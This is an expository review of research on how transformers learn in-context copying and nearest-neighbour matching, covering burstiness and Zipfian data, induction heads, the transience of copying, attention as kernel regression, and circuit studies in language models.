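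Two tests separated copying from memory. The first gave the model four drawings each of two characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to the characters. Memory could not help, and a guess between the two labels was right half the time. The second test used familiar characters but left the query's character out of the prompt, so only memory could help, and a guess was right about once in 1,600 tries. Success on the first test shows that a model can match new characters and copy their labels, but not whether it relies on the single nearest drawing or on several, because all four drawings of a character have the same label.

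The most important property was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together. A person's name may be rare in a language but occur ten times in one article. In a bursty training prompt, the query's character appeared three times among the eight drawings. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by repeating the most common label. As the share of bursty prompts increased, the model got better at copying labels for new characters and worse at remembering labels for old ones.

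To learn to copy, the model needed many rare characters as well as burstiness. With 90% of prompts bursty, copying improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, a number reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. More characters leave fewer chances to memorise each one, but that explains only part of the improvement, because the model with 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each. Some of the gain at 12,800 may also come from symmetrical characters, which look the same after a flip but get a new label, so the same drawing appears with two labels.

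Chan and colleagues tested the effect of changing labels by giving each character several possible labels and picking one at random to use throughout each prompt. The more labels a character had, the more the model copied. Such labels resemble an ambiguous word that keeps one meaning within a document but has another elsewhere, so nearby text is the best guide to its meaning.

They also varied how much the drawings of one character differed, from a single image to all 20 drawings. Greater variety increased copying because, although it made matching harder, it hampered memorisation even more.

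In all these experiments, models that copied well remembered poorly. Language models do both, and Chan and colleagues found that a model could learn to do both if some characters were much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the item with rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the ten most common make up about 29% of all appearances, compared with 0.08% if all are equally common. With this distribution, the model memorised the ten most common characters and still copied labels for new ones. With no skew it only copied, and with a stronger skew it lost the ability to copy. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent close to 1, although the best value for a model may depend on how it is trained.

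### Why copying starts suddenly

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a network small enough to examine in detail. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. The inputs are random vectors instead of drawings, and each prompt contains eight labelled items, with 32 possible labels. As in the larger models, bursty prompts, many classes and variety within classes all favoured copying over memory, and a Zipfian distribution with α = 1 allowed both.

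Reddy suggests that the network learns both strategies at the same time, each at its own speed, and learns little more of either once the loss is near zero. Extra classes and variety slow memorisation, while extra copies of the query's class speed up copying. With a Zipfian distribution, the network memorises the common classes early, and the many rare ones keep the loss high enough for it to learn copying too. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) also attributes the switch between strategies to differences in learning speed.

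Copying did not develop evenly. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first, then jumped almost to 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to pick any one of the labels in the prompt, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. This is blind copying. The jump came when an induction head formed, with four operations across the two layers:

1. In the first layer, each label attends to the item just before it.
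2. The head writes that item's content into spare entries of the label's vector.
3. In the second layer, the query attends to the label whose spare entries match it.
4. The head copies this label to the query's position, where the classifier reads it.

Reddy reduced the head to two adjustable numbers, one for the attention to the preceding item and one for the strength of the match with the query. With the classifier attached, this model depended on the data in the same way as the full network. This is strong evidence that the induction head accounts for the jump.

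A further simplification explains why the components have to develop in order. Let $a$ be the strength of attention to the preceding item, $b$ the strength of the match, and $c$ the classifier's ability to turn a copied label into the right answer. The query's score for the correct label is

$$y = b\,\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + N}.$$

With N labelled items and $M$ possible labels, the loss is then

$$L = \log\!\big(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\big),$$

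$$z = c\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = c\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}.$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the prompt, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that do not appear there. Training begins with $a$, $b$ and $c$ all at zero. A better match does not reduce the loss until the classifier can use a copied label, so the gradient for $b$ is zero until $c$ has grown. Attention to the preceding item likewise does not reduce the loss until the query is used to find a match, so the gradient for $a$ is zero until $b$ has grown.

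Only $c$ can improve at first, and the slope of the loss in its direction is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = -\frac{M-N}{M(2N+1)}.$$

For 8 items and 32 labels this slope is −0.044, so the loss falls slowly as the classifier learns to favour labels that appear in the prompt. Once $c$ is large enough, improvements in $b$ and $a$ reinforce each other, and the loss drops steeply.

If every possible label appears in every prompt, then $M = N$ and the formula gives a slope of zero, so copying a random label from the prompt is no better than guessing. Reddy tested this by using eight labels for eight items in the three-number version of the induction head. Only two of six training runs learned to copy from the matching item, while the others reached a worse solution. In this setting, learning to pick any label from the prompt helps the network learn to pick the right one.

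### Why copying can fade

Copying cannot reduce the loss to zero if some training prompts contain no match for the query. When Reddy included such prompts, the network always ended up relying on memorised labels. It kept both strategies only if other prompts used new classes with random labels, which required copying.

More surprisingly, copying can disappear even when every prompt contains a match. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the Omniglot experiments with only bursty prompts, running most of them for 50 million steps instead of the original 500,000. Copying emerged, peaked and then gradually faded while the training loss continued to fall.

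Making the network deeper did not consistently help. Using more characters made the decline gentler, and a Zipfian distribution with α = 1 delayed the peak. The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. At moderate strength it kept copying stable throughout the training runs, but the models then memorised few or no labels. Penalising only the attention layers did not prevent the decline. Copying lasted longer when the penalty was applied to the image encoder or to the feed-forward layers, where other studies have found much of a transformer's stored information. This suggests that copying had declined because increasing memorisation was displacing it.

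Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied the replacement in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each training prompt had two labelled drawings and a query, and one of the drawings always showed the same character as the query. The table lists their tests for a query X, which had label 24 during training. The other letters stand for different characters.

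| Prompt before the query X | Nearest-neighbour copying | Memory restricted to labels in the prompt | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 (labels swapped) | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| X 0, Y 1 (new labels) | 0 | a guess | 24 |
| Z 24, Y 25 (right label, wrong character) | a guess | 24 | 24 |
| Z 26, Y 25 (no match and no right label) | a guess | a guess | 24 |

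With swapped labels, the network first answered 25, as it would by copying, but by the end of training it answered 24. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts. The network had learned to look among the labels in the prompt for the one that belonged to the query's character, whichever drawing that label followed. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The network had not simply memorised the answers, because it barely exceeded chance in the last test. Someone who checked only whether its answers came from the prompt would mistake this strategy for copying from a matching example.

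The two strategies differ in the first layer but use nearly the same second layer, which attends to a label and copies it to the output. In nearest-neighbour copying, the first layer gives each label information about the drawing before it, and the query matches that drawing. Later in training, each position attends mainly to itself in the first layer, so each label carries information about itself, and the query matches the label that the query drawing had during training.

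To check this, the researchers combined the first layer from various stages of training with the second layer as it was at the end of training. Each combined network behaved almost exactly like the original network at the stage its first layer came from, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's balance between the two strategies hardly changed afterwards.

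Because the strategies share a layer, they also help each other. When the researchers reshuffled all the labels for every prompt, so that only copying could work, a network trained from scratch stayed stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data. That layer had once taken part in copying, which might have explained the benefit, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network whose training data never allowed copying. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million prompts into training still worked, but earlier and later ones did not. Changing labels can therefore favour copying, as Chan and colleagues found, but copying can still be hard to learn when no other strategy is available.

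Singh and colleagues summarise the process in a mathematical model where each strategy needs three components to work. The strategies share two of these. The third contains 20 numbers for copying and 160 for the other strategy, so copying develops first. The model also gives copying a small permanent error and makes the two strategies' third components suppress each other. In simulated training, copying emerged quickly and then gave way to the slower, more accurate strategy, but when the permanent error was removed, copying persisted.

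In the real network, such an error probably comes from differences between drawings. Copying has to match the query to another person's drawing of the same character, while the rival strategy matches it to a label that always looks the same. The researchers therefore trained a network on prompts in which the matching drawing was identical to the query. Copying then persisted, and in a 12-layer version with eight labelled drawings, it showed no sign of declining during the experiment.

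Having many drawings of each character makes memorisation harder and helps copying emerge. But it also makes the query a poorer match for its nearest example, which gives the rival strategy an advantage later. This fits the 2023 experiments, in which more drawings per character led to a higher peak in copying and a steeper decline.

Reddy's network never lost the ability to copy, and he suggested that larger networks might be able to memorise the training data slowly. But the network in the 2025 experiments also had only two attention layers, so depth alone cannot explain the difference. These results also don't establish that copying fades in language models. Singh, Chan and colleagues saw it fade when they replaced the drawings with token vectors from the LLaMA language models, but the task was still to label single items. Natural text has many rare words and a Zipfian distribution, both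 of which delayed the fading in their experiments.

### Why recurrent networks have more difficulty

Whether a model learns to copy depends on its architecture as well as its training data. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running summary in a memory of fixed size. These networks had the same number of layers and weights as the transformer and the same training data, but none performed above chance on new characters, even after an extensive search for better training settings.

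Bhattamishra and colleagues prove one disadvantage of recurrent networks. In their task, items and labels occupy separate positions, and the nearest item is closer to the query than any other item by at least some minimum amount. The vectors in their small two-layer transformer grow only with log N, where N is the length of the input. The first layer finds the item closest to the query and retrieves the position of its label. The second layer retrieves the label from that position. The construction has to keep the query from matching itself, as κ does in Li and colleagues' model, and from accidentally matching a label vector.

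Reddy's trained network also needed two layers but used them differently. The first attached each item's content to its label, and the second found the match. Li and colleagues' single layer received each item's content already combined with its label.

A recurrent network has to read the demonstrations before it knows what the query will be. Since any of them might turn out to be the nearest, its memory must preserve enough information to answer every possible query. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a memory of $m$ numbers with $p$ bits each can handle all inputs of length N only if

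$$m \ge \frac{N}{2p}.$$

The memory must therefore grow in proportion to the input. A transformer instead stores a separate vector for every position and reads them after the query arrives. Its total storage also grows with the input, but the number of weights it needs grows far more slowly.

The limit is very loose for short prompts. A memory of 128 numbers with 64 bits each satisfies it for inputs of up to about 16,000 positions, and the Omniglot prompts had only 17. The proof therefore cannot explain why the recurrent networks failed there. They may have had enough memory, but they did not learn to use it for copying during training.

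## How many neighbours a trained model consults

A model that copies a single label also copies its mistakes. Suppose that all the demonstrations near the query have the same true label, but that each label shown in the prompt has a 20% chance of being wrong. Copying the nearest label then gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. A majority vote among the five nearest goes wrong only if at least three of them carry the wrong label, which has probability

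$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058.$$

Voting over more neighbours helps only if the additional neighbours share the query's true label. The last column of the table gives the error rates when the three nearest demonstrations share that label and all the others have the opposite true label.

| Neighbours in the vote | Error if all share the query's true label | Error if only the nearest three do |
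|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 78.4% |

The best number of neighbours depends on how often labels are wrong and how quickly the true label changes with distance from the query. A few demonstrations give little information about either, but a model trained on thousands of prompts can learn the typical values of both.

### Attention as kernel regression

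Softmax attention has no setting for the number of neighbours, but its sharpness β has a similar effect. Statisticians know this kind of weighted average as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, after two papers from 1964. It predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i k_h(x_q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j k_h(x_q, x_j)},$$

where the kernel $k_h$ is a function that gives nearby points more weight than distant ones. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x_q - x_i\|^2/2h^2)$. Its bandwidth $h$ sets how far away a point can be and still count.

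For vectors of length one, the squared distance from the query is $2 - 2m_i$, where $m_i$ is again the similarity, so the kernel equals $e^{-1/h^2}e^{m_i/h^2}$. The first factor is the same for every demonstration and cancels, which leaves softmax attention with $\beta = 1/h^2$. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) states the same result in terms of the softmax temperature, $1/\beta$, whose square root is the bandwidth. A sharpness $\beta$ of 10 gives a bandwidth of 0.32, and a sharpness of 100 gives 0.1. For scale, two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart.

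*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) emphasises that attention learns its measure of similarity from the training labels, whereas the classical estimator takes the distance between points as given. Training can therefore change both the size and the shape of the attention window, the neighbourhood whose labels receive non-negligible weight.

### How training sets the window

Collins and colleagues worked out which window a single softmax head should learn. Each training prompt has its own function $f$, drawn at random. The prompt gives $n$ inputs, each with a numerical label equal to the value of $f$ at that point plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the head has to predict the true value of $f$ at the query. The functions share a limit on their steepness, the Lipschitz constant $L$, so $f$ changes by at most $Lr$ between two inputs a distance $r$ apart.

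When the inputs cover the sphere evenly, symmetry reduces the best score matrix to a multiple of the identity, much as it did in Li and colleagues' proof. Only β is left to learn. For a given set of inputs, the expected squared error is

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\big(f(x_i) - f(x_q)\big)\Big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2.$$

The first term is the squared bias, which arises because the true values at other points differ from the value at the query. Narrowing the window usually reduces it. The second term is the variance, the noise that remains after averaging. With equal weights on $k$ demonstrations, $\sum_i w_i^2$ is $1/k$, so the inverse of this sum can be read as an effective number of neighbours. For the five points in the first section, this number is 4.6 at β = 1 and 2.0 at β = 10.

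In the extreme case where every training function is constant, distant labels are as informative as near ones, so averaging them adds no bias. The best β is then zero, which gives all $n$ labels equal weight and cuts the noise variance to $\sigma^2/n$.

At the other extreme, each demonstration determines the target value at every point closer to it than to any other demonstration. Other demonstrations' labels would only make the estimate less accurate, so the head should attend only to the nearest one, even if that label is noisy. Li and colleagues' training task is an example of this case. The target was always the nearest label, and β grew without limit.

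For cases in between, Collins and colleagues prove bounds on the best β. One of their function families consists of functions with one slope on one side of a plane and another slope on the other side. With $d$ for the dimension of the inputs, the best β for this family lies between constant multiples of

$$\Lambda^{1/(d+2)} \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda^{2/(d+2)}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

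The window therefore narrows with steeper functions and widens with noisier labels. It also narrows with more demonstrations, because some are then likely to lie very close to the query. Doubling the steepness, halving the standard deviation of the noise or quadrupling the number of demonstrations each multiplies Λ by four. In five dimensions, a fourfold increase raises the lower bound by a factor of about 1.2 and the upper bound by about 1.5, so the optimal window changes rather slowly. The proof requires the noise to be neither negligible nor overwhelming.

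The simulations agreed with the predicted directions. The researchers trained heads on five-dimensional inputs, usually with 20 demonstrations, and varied one quantity at a time. Steeper functions led to a larger score matrix, which means a narrower window. The matrix grew more slowly with noisier labels and faster with more demonstrations. The same pattern held for cosine functions, which the theorem does not cover.

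Training can also narrow the window only in the directions that affect the labels in the training tasks, which changes which example counts as nearest. In another set of tasks, the inputs had ten dimensions but the labels depended on only two. After training, the heads' attention depended very little on the other eight, so two inputs that differed only in those eight counted as near neighbours. Collins and colleagues prove that this is optimal for linear functions, but their proof covers only noise-free labels or exactly two demonstrations.

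Linear attention cannot adjust its window, because a larger multiplier leaves its relative weights unchanged. For the two-slope functions, Collins and colleagues prove that linear attention's error stays above a constant multiple of $L^2$ no matter how many demonstrations it receives. The softmax head's error has an upper bound that falls as the number of demonstrations grows.

Part of this disadvantage is unrelated to windows. The output of their linear head always changes sign when the query does, so the head cannot represent any constant function except zero. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) likewise finds more than one cause in classification tasks. In its experiments, a trained softmax layer did better than even a kernel method whose width was tuned by search, apparently because the softmax layer gave more confident answers on easier prompts.

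### When the training window is wrong for the prompt

The head learns β, which sets the width of its window, during training and then uses the same value on every prompt. If the new functions are steeper than the training functions, the window is too wide and the head averages in labels from examples too far away to be relevant. If they are flatter, the window is too narrow and the head leaves in noise that averaging over more examples would have removed.

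In simulations with 200 demonstrations, Collins and colleagues tested heads on cosine functions of a fixed steepness. Heads trained on cosines ten times steeper or ten times flatter did much worse than a head trained at the same steepness as the test. When steepness was equal, heads trained on straight-line, two-slope or cosine functions performed about equally well on all three types.

The researchers conclude that a match in steepness is both necessary and sufficient for good predictions on new tasks, but their theorem does not fully establish that it is necessary. For steeper test functions, the theorem's lower bound on the error still shrinks as the number of training demonstrations grows, and this bound exceeds the upper bound for matched functions only if the mismatch is large enough.

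A mismatch in label noise between training and the prompt should do similar damage, although Collins and colleagues did not test one. If the nearest label was nearly always right during training, the model should learn a narrow window. The window stays narrow when a prompt contains mislabelled examples, so a mislabelled nearest example can outweigh many correctly labelled ones slightly farther away.

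If an attention head's scores depend only on the inputs, contradictory labels in the prompt don't change how many neighbours it consults. It gives the nearest example the same weight whether the next ten all share its label or all have a different one. To consult more neighbours when labels conflict, the model would need another component that compares the labels and changes the scores.

### Why one layer cannot take a majority vote

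Using more neighbours averages out noise, but a single layer whose output is the prediction still cannot reproduce the K-nearest-neighbour rule for odd K from 3 to N − 2. Wu and Cao's proof covers unit-length inputs in at least two dimensions, with labels of +1 and −1, and holds for any fixed, finite weights.

The result holds even if the distances from the query to successive neighbours differ by at least a margin γ and the farthest demonstration is at least γ from the point opposite the query. The margin can be as large as $2/(N+K+1)$, or about 0.22 for N = 5 demonstrations and K = 3.

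In the five-point example, the nearest point, A, has the label +1, and the next two, B and C, have −1, so a three-neighbour vote requires B and C together to outweigh A. If the two distant points, D and E, move closer to the query than A while A, B and C stay where they are, D and E cancel in the vote because they have opposite labels. A is then the third neighbour and decides the vote, while B and C no longer count. A must now outweigh B and C together.

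No fixed layer can satisfy both requirements. The ratio of A's weight to B's depends on their own distances from the query, so moving D and E does not change it. Treating D and E unequally does not help, because the layer must also give the right answer when their labels are swapped. The general proof extends this conflict to larger K and to layers that treat prompt positions differently.

### Voting one neighbour at a time

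The same layer can carry out the vote if it runs several times and writes down an intermediate result after each run. This is a simple form of chain of thought, in which a model generates intermediate steps before its answer. In Wu and Cao's construction, each demonstration carries a unique tag, a vector orthogonal to all the other tags. The query has its own tag and a label slot that starts at zero. The procedure then works as follows:

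1. The layer attends to the nearest demonstration and adds its label and tag to a copy of the query.
2. It appends this copy to the prompt, where it serves as the query for the next run.
3. Any demonstration whose tag is already in the copy loses a fixed amount κ from its score, so the next nearest one now has the top score.
4. After K runs, the label slot holds the sum of the K nearest labels, and its sign is the majority.

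The penalty κ is twice the sharpness β, which is equivalent to subtracting 2 from a used demonstration's similarity to the query. Similarities between unit vectors range from −1 to 1, so this puts the used demonstration below every unused one, provided no unused one lies exactly opposite the query. The same penalty keeps the layer from attending to the query or to its own earlier results. The table shows the procedure on the five points, with scores divided by β.

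| Run | A | B | C | D | E | Demonstration selected | Sum of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A (+1) | +1 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | B (−1) | 0 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | C (−1) | −1 |

Each run still copies a single neighbour, so the layer must be very sharp. Wu and Cao prove that for any margin, some finite sharpness is enough to answer every prompt with that margin correctly, except when K is even and the vote is tied.

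They also prove that gradient descent can find these weights. The training inputs and labels are random, as in Li and colleagues' task, and N must be at least of order $\sqrt d$. The model is trained only on the first run, where the target is the query with the nearest demonstration's label and tag added. β and κ start from zero and grow without limit, and their ratio approaches the required value of two, whereas Li and colleagues' proof needed κ to start large. Repeating the learned step then gives the majority for any K up to N, although the model was never trained on majority votes.

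However, much of the method comes from the training target, which requires the model to retrieve one neighbour and record which one it used. The proof also fixes the matrix that copies labels and tags, but this matters less, because the same structure emerged in an experiment that trained both matrices from random values.

Models trained on majority votes without intermediate steps did not learn to take them. Wu and Cao trained separate models to give the majority answer of the three or five nearest neighbours in one run, with 40 demonstrations in ten dimensions, and tested them on prompts without near-ties.

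| Model with one head and one layer | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Direct, trained on K = 3 | 100.0% | 74.7% | not tested |
| Direct, trained on K = 5 | 99.6% | not tested | 68.8% |

The direct models had learned to return the label of the nearest demonstration. With random labels, that label disagrees with the majority of three neighbours only if both of the others differ from it, which happens a quarter of the time. Copying it would therefore give 75% accuracy, and the same calculation gives 68.75% for five neighbours. Both figures are very close to the measured accuracy. The nearest demonstration may not have had all the weight, since any share over half is enough to decide the sign of the prediction.

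Using four heads or two layers barely changed the direct models' scores. This suggests the preference for one neighbour is not just a limitation of the smallest possible network. Much larger networks may be able to represent the vote, but Wu and Cao did not test whether they would learn it in training.

### Deeper networks and language models

Collins and colleagues analysed only one layer because each layer of a deeper network changes the vectors that the next layer compares. A deeper network can also do things that no single window allows. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* describes transformers of up to 16 layers, trained from scratch to label strings of bits. Every prompt used a new function, so the models had to learn it from the examples. The table compares the models' accuracy on the last string in the prompt with that of a nearest-neighbour rule.

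| How the function sets the label | Bits | Labelled examples | Nearest-neighbour rule | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction: 1 if certain bits all have specified values | 28 | 69 | 81.3% | 100.0% |
| Majority: the most common value among certain bits | 28 | 99 | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| Parity: 1 if an odd number of two chosen bits are 1 | 10 | 139 | 81.7% | 53.7% |
| The label of the nearest earlier string | 10 | 99 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

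The transformers learned the nearest-neighbour rule when that was the task, but they learned a better method for conjunctions and majorities. On parity they did little better than guessing, even though copying from neighbours would have worked fairly well. So these models did not fall back on nearest-neighbour copying when they could not learn a rule.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on conjunction prompts. Half began with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that uniquely identifies the function, and half contained only random examples. The trained model adapted its method to the prompt, using a faster one when there was a teaching sequence and a slower, more general one otherwise. A model trained on both clean and noisy prompts might similarly learn to consult more neighbours when labels conflict, but the experiment did not test this.

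The same researchers froze the weights of GPT-2, a language model, and trained only new input and output layers. Each prompt contained 100 strings. The first 20 had random labels, and each of the other 80 had the label of the nearest earlier string. GPT-2 labelled those 80 almost perfectly. A transformer of the same size with random frozen weights did little better than chance after the same training, so GPT-2 must have learned the necessary mechanism from ordinary text.

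*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* reports tests of GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B, all models from 2023 or earlier, on conjunction and majority tasks with no extra training. For strings of up to seven bits, all three matched or beat a rule that copies the label of the single nearest example. At 15 bits, GPT-4 still did slightly better than the rule.

The shorter strings are a weak test of generalisation because the model has often already seen the query and can look up its label. There are only 32 strings of five bits, so after 50 random examples, there is about an 80% chance that a random query has already appeared. The chance falls to 32% for seven bits, and for 15 bits it is only 0.3%, even after 100 examples.

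Similar accuracy also does not show that a language model copies from the nearest string, because a model that had partly learned the conjunction could reach the same score with different errors.

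## How language models match and copy examples

Researchers test whether a language model copied a label by looking at where its attention heads attend, then disabling heads or replacing their outputs to see whether the answer changes. They first studied heads that repeat text exactly. It is harder to establish how far the same mechanism extends to examples that are only similar.

### From repeated text to similar examples

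Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the model has to predict the next token. Two heads in different layers work together, as in Reddy's small network. The head in the earlier layer records, at each position, the token just before it. At the second "cat", the head in the later layer, called the induction head, looks for a position where the recorded token is also "cat".

| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
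|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the token before it | none | The | cat | sat | on | the |
| Match with the current token, "cat" | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The match is at "sat", so the head copies "sat" and makes it a more likely continuation. Once the model has written "sat", the matching record is at "on", and the model can repeat the whole sentence this way. A single layer cannot do this because a similarity score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and the vector at "sat" contains no information about "cat" until an earlier head adds it.

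Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. The model cannot have memorised such a sequence in training, so a head that attends to the right token and makes it more likely must be using the context. They propose that similar circuits also carry out a "fuzzy" or nearest-neighbour version,

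$$[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B],$$

where $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$. In a prompt with demonstrations, $A^*$ could be an earlier review, $B^*$ its label and $A$ the query.

One attention head in a model with 13 billion weights can both match examples by category and copy them exactly. In one test, the prompt contained short lines in four patterns, such as a month followed by an animal, and each line ended with a number for its pattern. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line "April fish", which has the same pattern, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention in the right places, whereas spreading it evenly over the earlier lines would give about 25%. The head also passed the test with repeated random tokens, which requires exact copying.

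The example shows that fuzzy matching occurs, but not how much a model depends on it. The evidence on that point is strongest for small models. Removing the induction heads from small models built only from attention layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. It also caused a large loss in small models that have feed-forward layers as well, but Olsson and colleagues consider this only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism. They did not remove heads from their largest models. The evidence there is mostly that induction heads form during the same short period of training in which in-context learning improves sharply, but something else that develops then could be responsible for the improvement.

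They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can improve on this measure by repeating names and phrases, without learning any task from demonstrations.

### Encoding, merging and retrieving

A review is many tokens long, so a model has to summarise it before a head can match it with another. Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, divide the process into three steps:

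1. **Encode.** The model gathers the meaning of each input into the vector at the last token before the label, such as the colon in "Label:".
2. **Merge.** Attention heads copy this information to the label token, whose vector then represents both the input and the label.
3. **Retrieve.** At the colon after the query, other heads look for label tokens whose merged vectors resemble the encoded query, and copy their labels.

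The last two steps form an induction circuit that matches whole inputs instead of single tokens. Cho and colleagues looked for all three steps in four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using six sentence-classification datasets and usually four demonstrations.

For the first step, they found that a simple classifier could identify an input's class from only the vector at the colon. These vectors were more similar for inputs that were close together in the prompt, which may explain why later demonstrations often influence the answer more. In the second step, the heads merged an input with its label whether or not the label was correct. The third step was the least accurate, since more than half of the heads that attended strongly to labels did not favour the correct one.

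To test whether the steps affect the answer, Cho and colleagues blocked the corresponding attention connections in every layer of Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights. Its accuracy was 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none. Guessing would give 32.5%.

| Blocked connection | Step | Change in accuracy, in points | Change after blocking as many random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
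| From each demonstration's text to its colon | Encode | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| From the query's text to its colon | Encode | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| From each demonstration's colon to its label | Merge | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| From the labels to the query's colon | Retrieve | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Every cut lowered accuracy more than its control did, so all these connections contribute. But the results do not fit a single chain in which each step depends on the one before. Blocking retrieval left accuracy at 58.3%, above the 50.7% reached without demonstrations, so retrieval cannot be the only way demonstrations help. Blocking the merging step lowered accuracy even less, although retrieval should be useless without it. Blocking the encoding of the demonstrations made the model less accurate than if it had seen none, so that cut must have disrupted more than the use of examples.

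Cho and colleagues conclude that the model also uses other routes in parallel. For instance, the colon of each demonstration already holds the model's own prediction of the label, and later colons can copy that prediction. Blocking all connections between colons reduced accuracy by 1.6 points. A label token might also take information from the demonstration's text without going through the colon.

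Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found heads that do read the text directly, in three language models with three to four billion weights. Their prompts contained up to twelve short sentences in two classes, such as pleasant and unpleasant experiences, mostly with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They made pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect, then transplanted keys, values or head outputs from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other. They measured how this changed the correct label's lead, which is the natural logarithm of its probability minus the natural logarithm of the other label's probability. A lead of one nat, the unit of this measure, means that the correct label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

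Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt changed the model's answer. In Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, transplanting only the values at the label tokens in nine upper layers reproduced 86% of the effect. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class reduced one label's lead over the other by 2.87 nats, and transplanting the keys at the label tokens reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. The formula for a weighted average of labels has the same arrangement, with inputs in the keys and labels in the values.

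However, the keys that affected the answer did not distinguish between sentences of the same class. Replacing a demonstration with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the lead by only 0.08 nats. The heads were therefore matching the query's class and copying from all the demonstrations that shared it, which is closer to a vote than to copying from the nearest example. This does not rule out a special effect when one demonstration nearly duplicates the query, because the replacement sentences matched the originals only in class and length.

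Retrieval was also spread across about ninety heads in Qwen3-4B, and disabling any one head reduced the lead by at most 0.14 nats. Disabling twenty of the retrieval heads together reduced it by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Another two dozen heads suppressed the most recent label. Without them, the lead nearly tripled on average, but the model became biased towards that label.

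Retrieval also depended on whether any label had appeared more than once. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. When no label repeated, retrieval heads shifted much of their attention to the first token, the attention sink. Gao and Gao isolated the internal signal for repetition and added it to prompts without repeated labels, which drew the heads' attention away from the sink.

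Heads that match demonstrations can therefore use a sink as a "no match" item. But the signal depends on repeated labels rather than on how well the query fits the examples, so it should not prevent copying when the examples are irrelevant but their labels repeat. Its strength also varies between models. Without repeated labels, Qwen3-4B still gave one of the prompt's labels 10% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B did so 67% of the time.

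### Evidence for a weighted vote

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models roughly perform kernel regression on their demonstrations. They prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the predictions of an ideal predictor trained on text from a certain kind of random process would approach a similarity-weighted average of the labels, apart from a remaining error that depends on the task. Because the proof is about an ideal predictor, they also examined GPT-J, the six-billion-weight model from the review experiments.

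Their test used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For each attention head, they averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighted by how much attention the head paid to each demonstration, and compared the result with GPT-J's answer. For the best heads, in layers 16 to 21, the two answers matched up to 89.2% of the time. The answers reconstructed from the heads were correct up to 86.4% of the time, and GPT-J's were correct 89.6% of the time. Two methods with those accuracies would agree on only about 79% of cases if their errors were unrelated. The heads' weights therefore seem to reflect some of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, although choosing the best of many heads makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is.

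Kernel regression predicts this agreement, but the agreement does not show that the weighted vote produces the answer. By layer 16, the model may already have recognised the query as positive from what it learned about film reviews in training. A head could then attend to the "positive" labels because they match this conclusion. The head's attention weights would predict the answer very well even if the answer would be the same without the head. This explanation is less plausible with arbitrary labels, because the model has to learn from the prompt what "foo" means.

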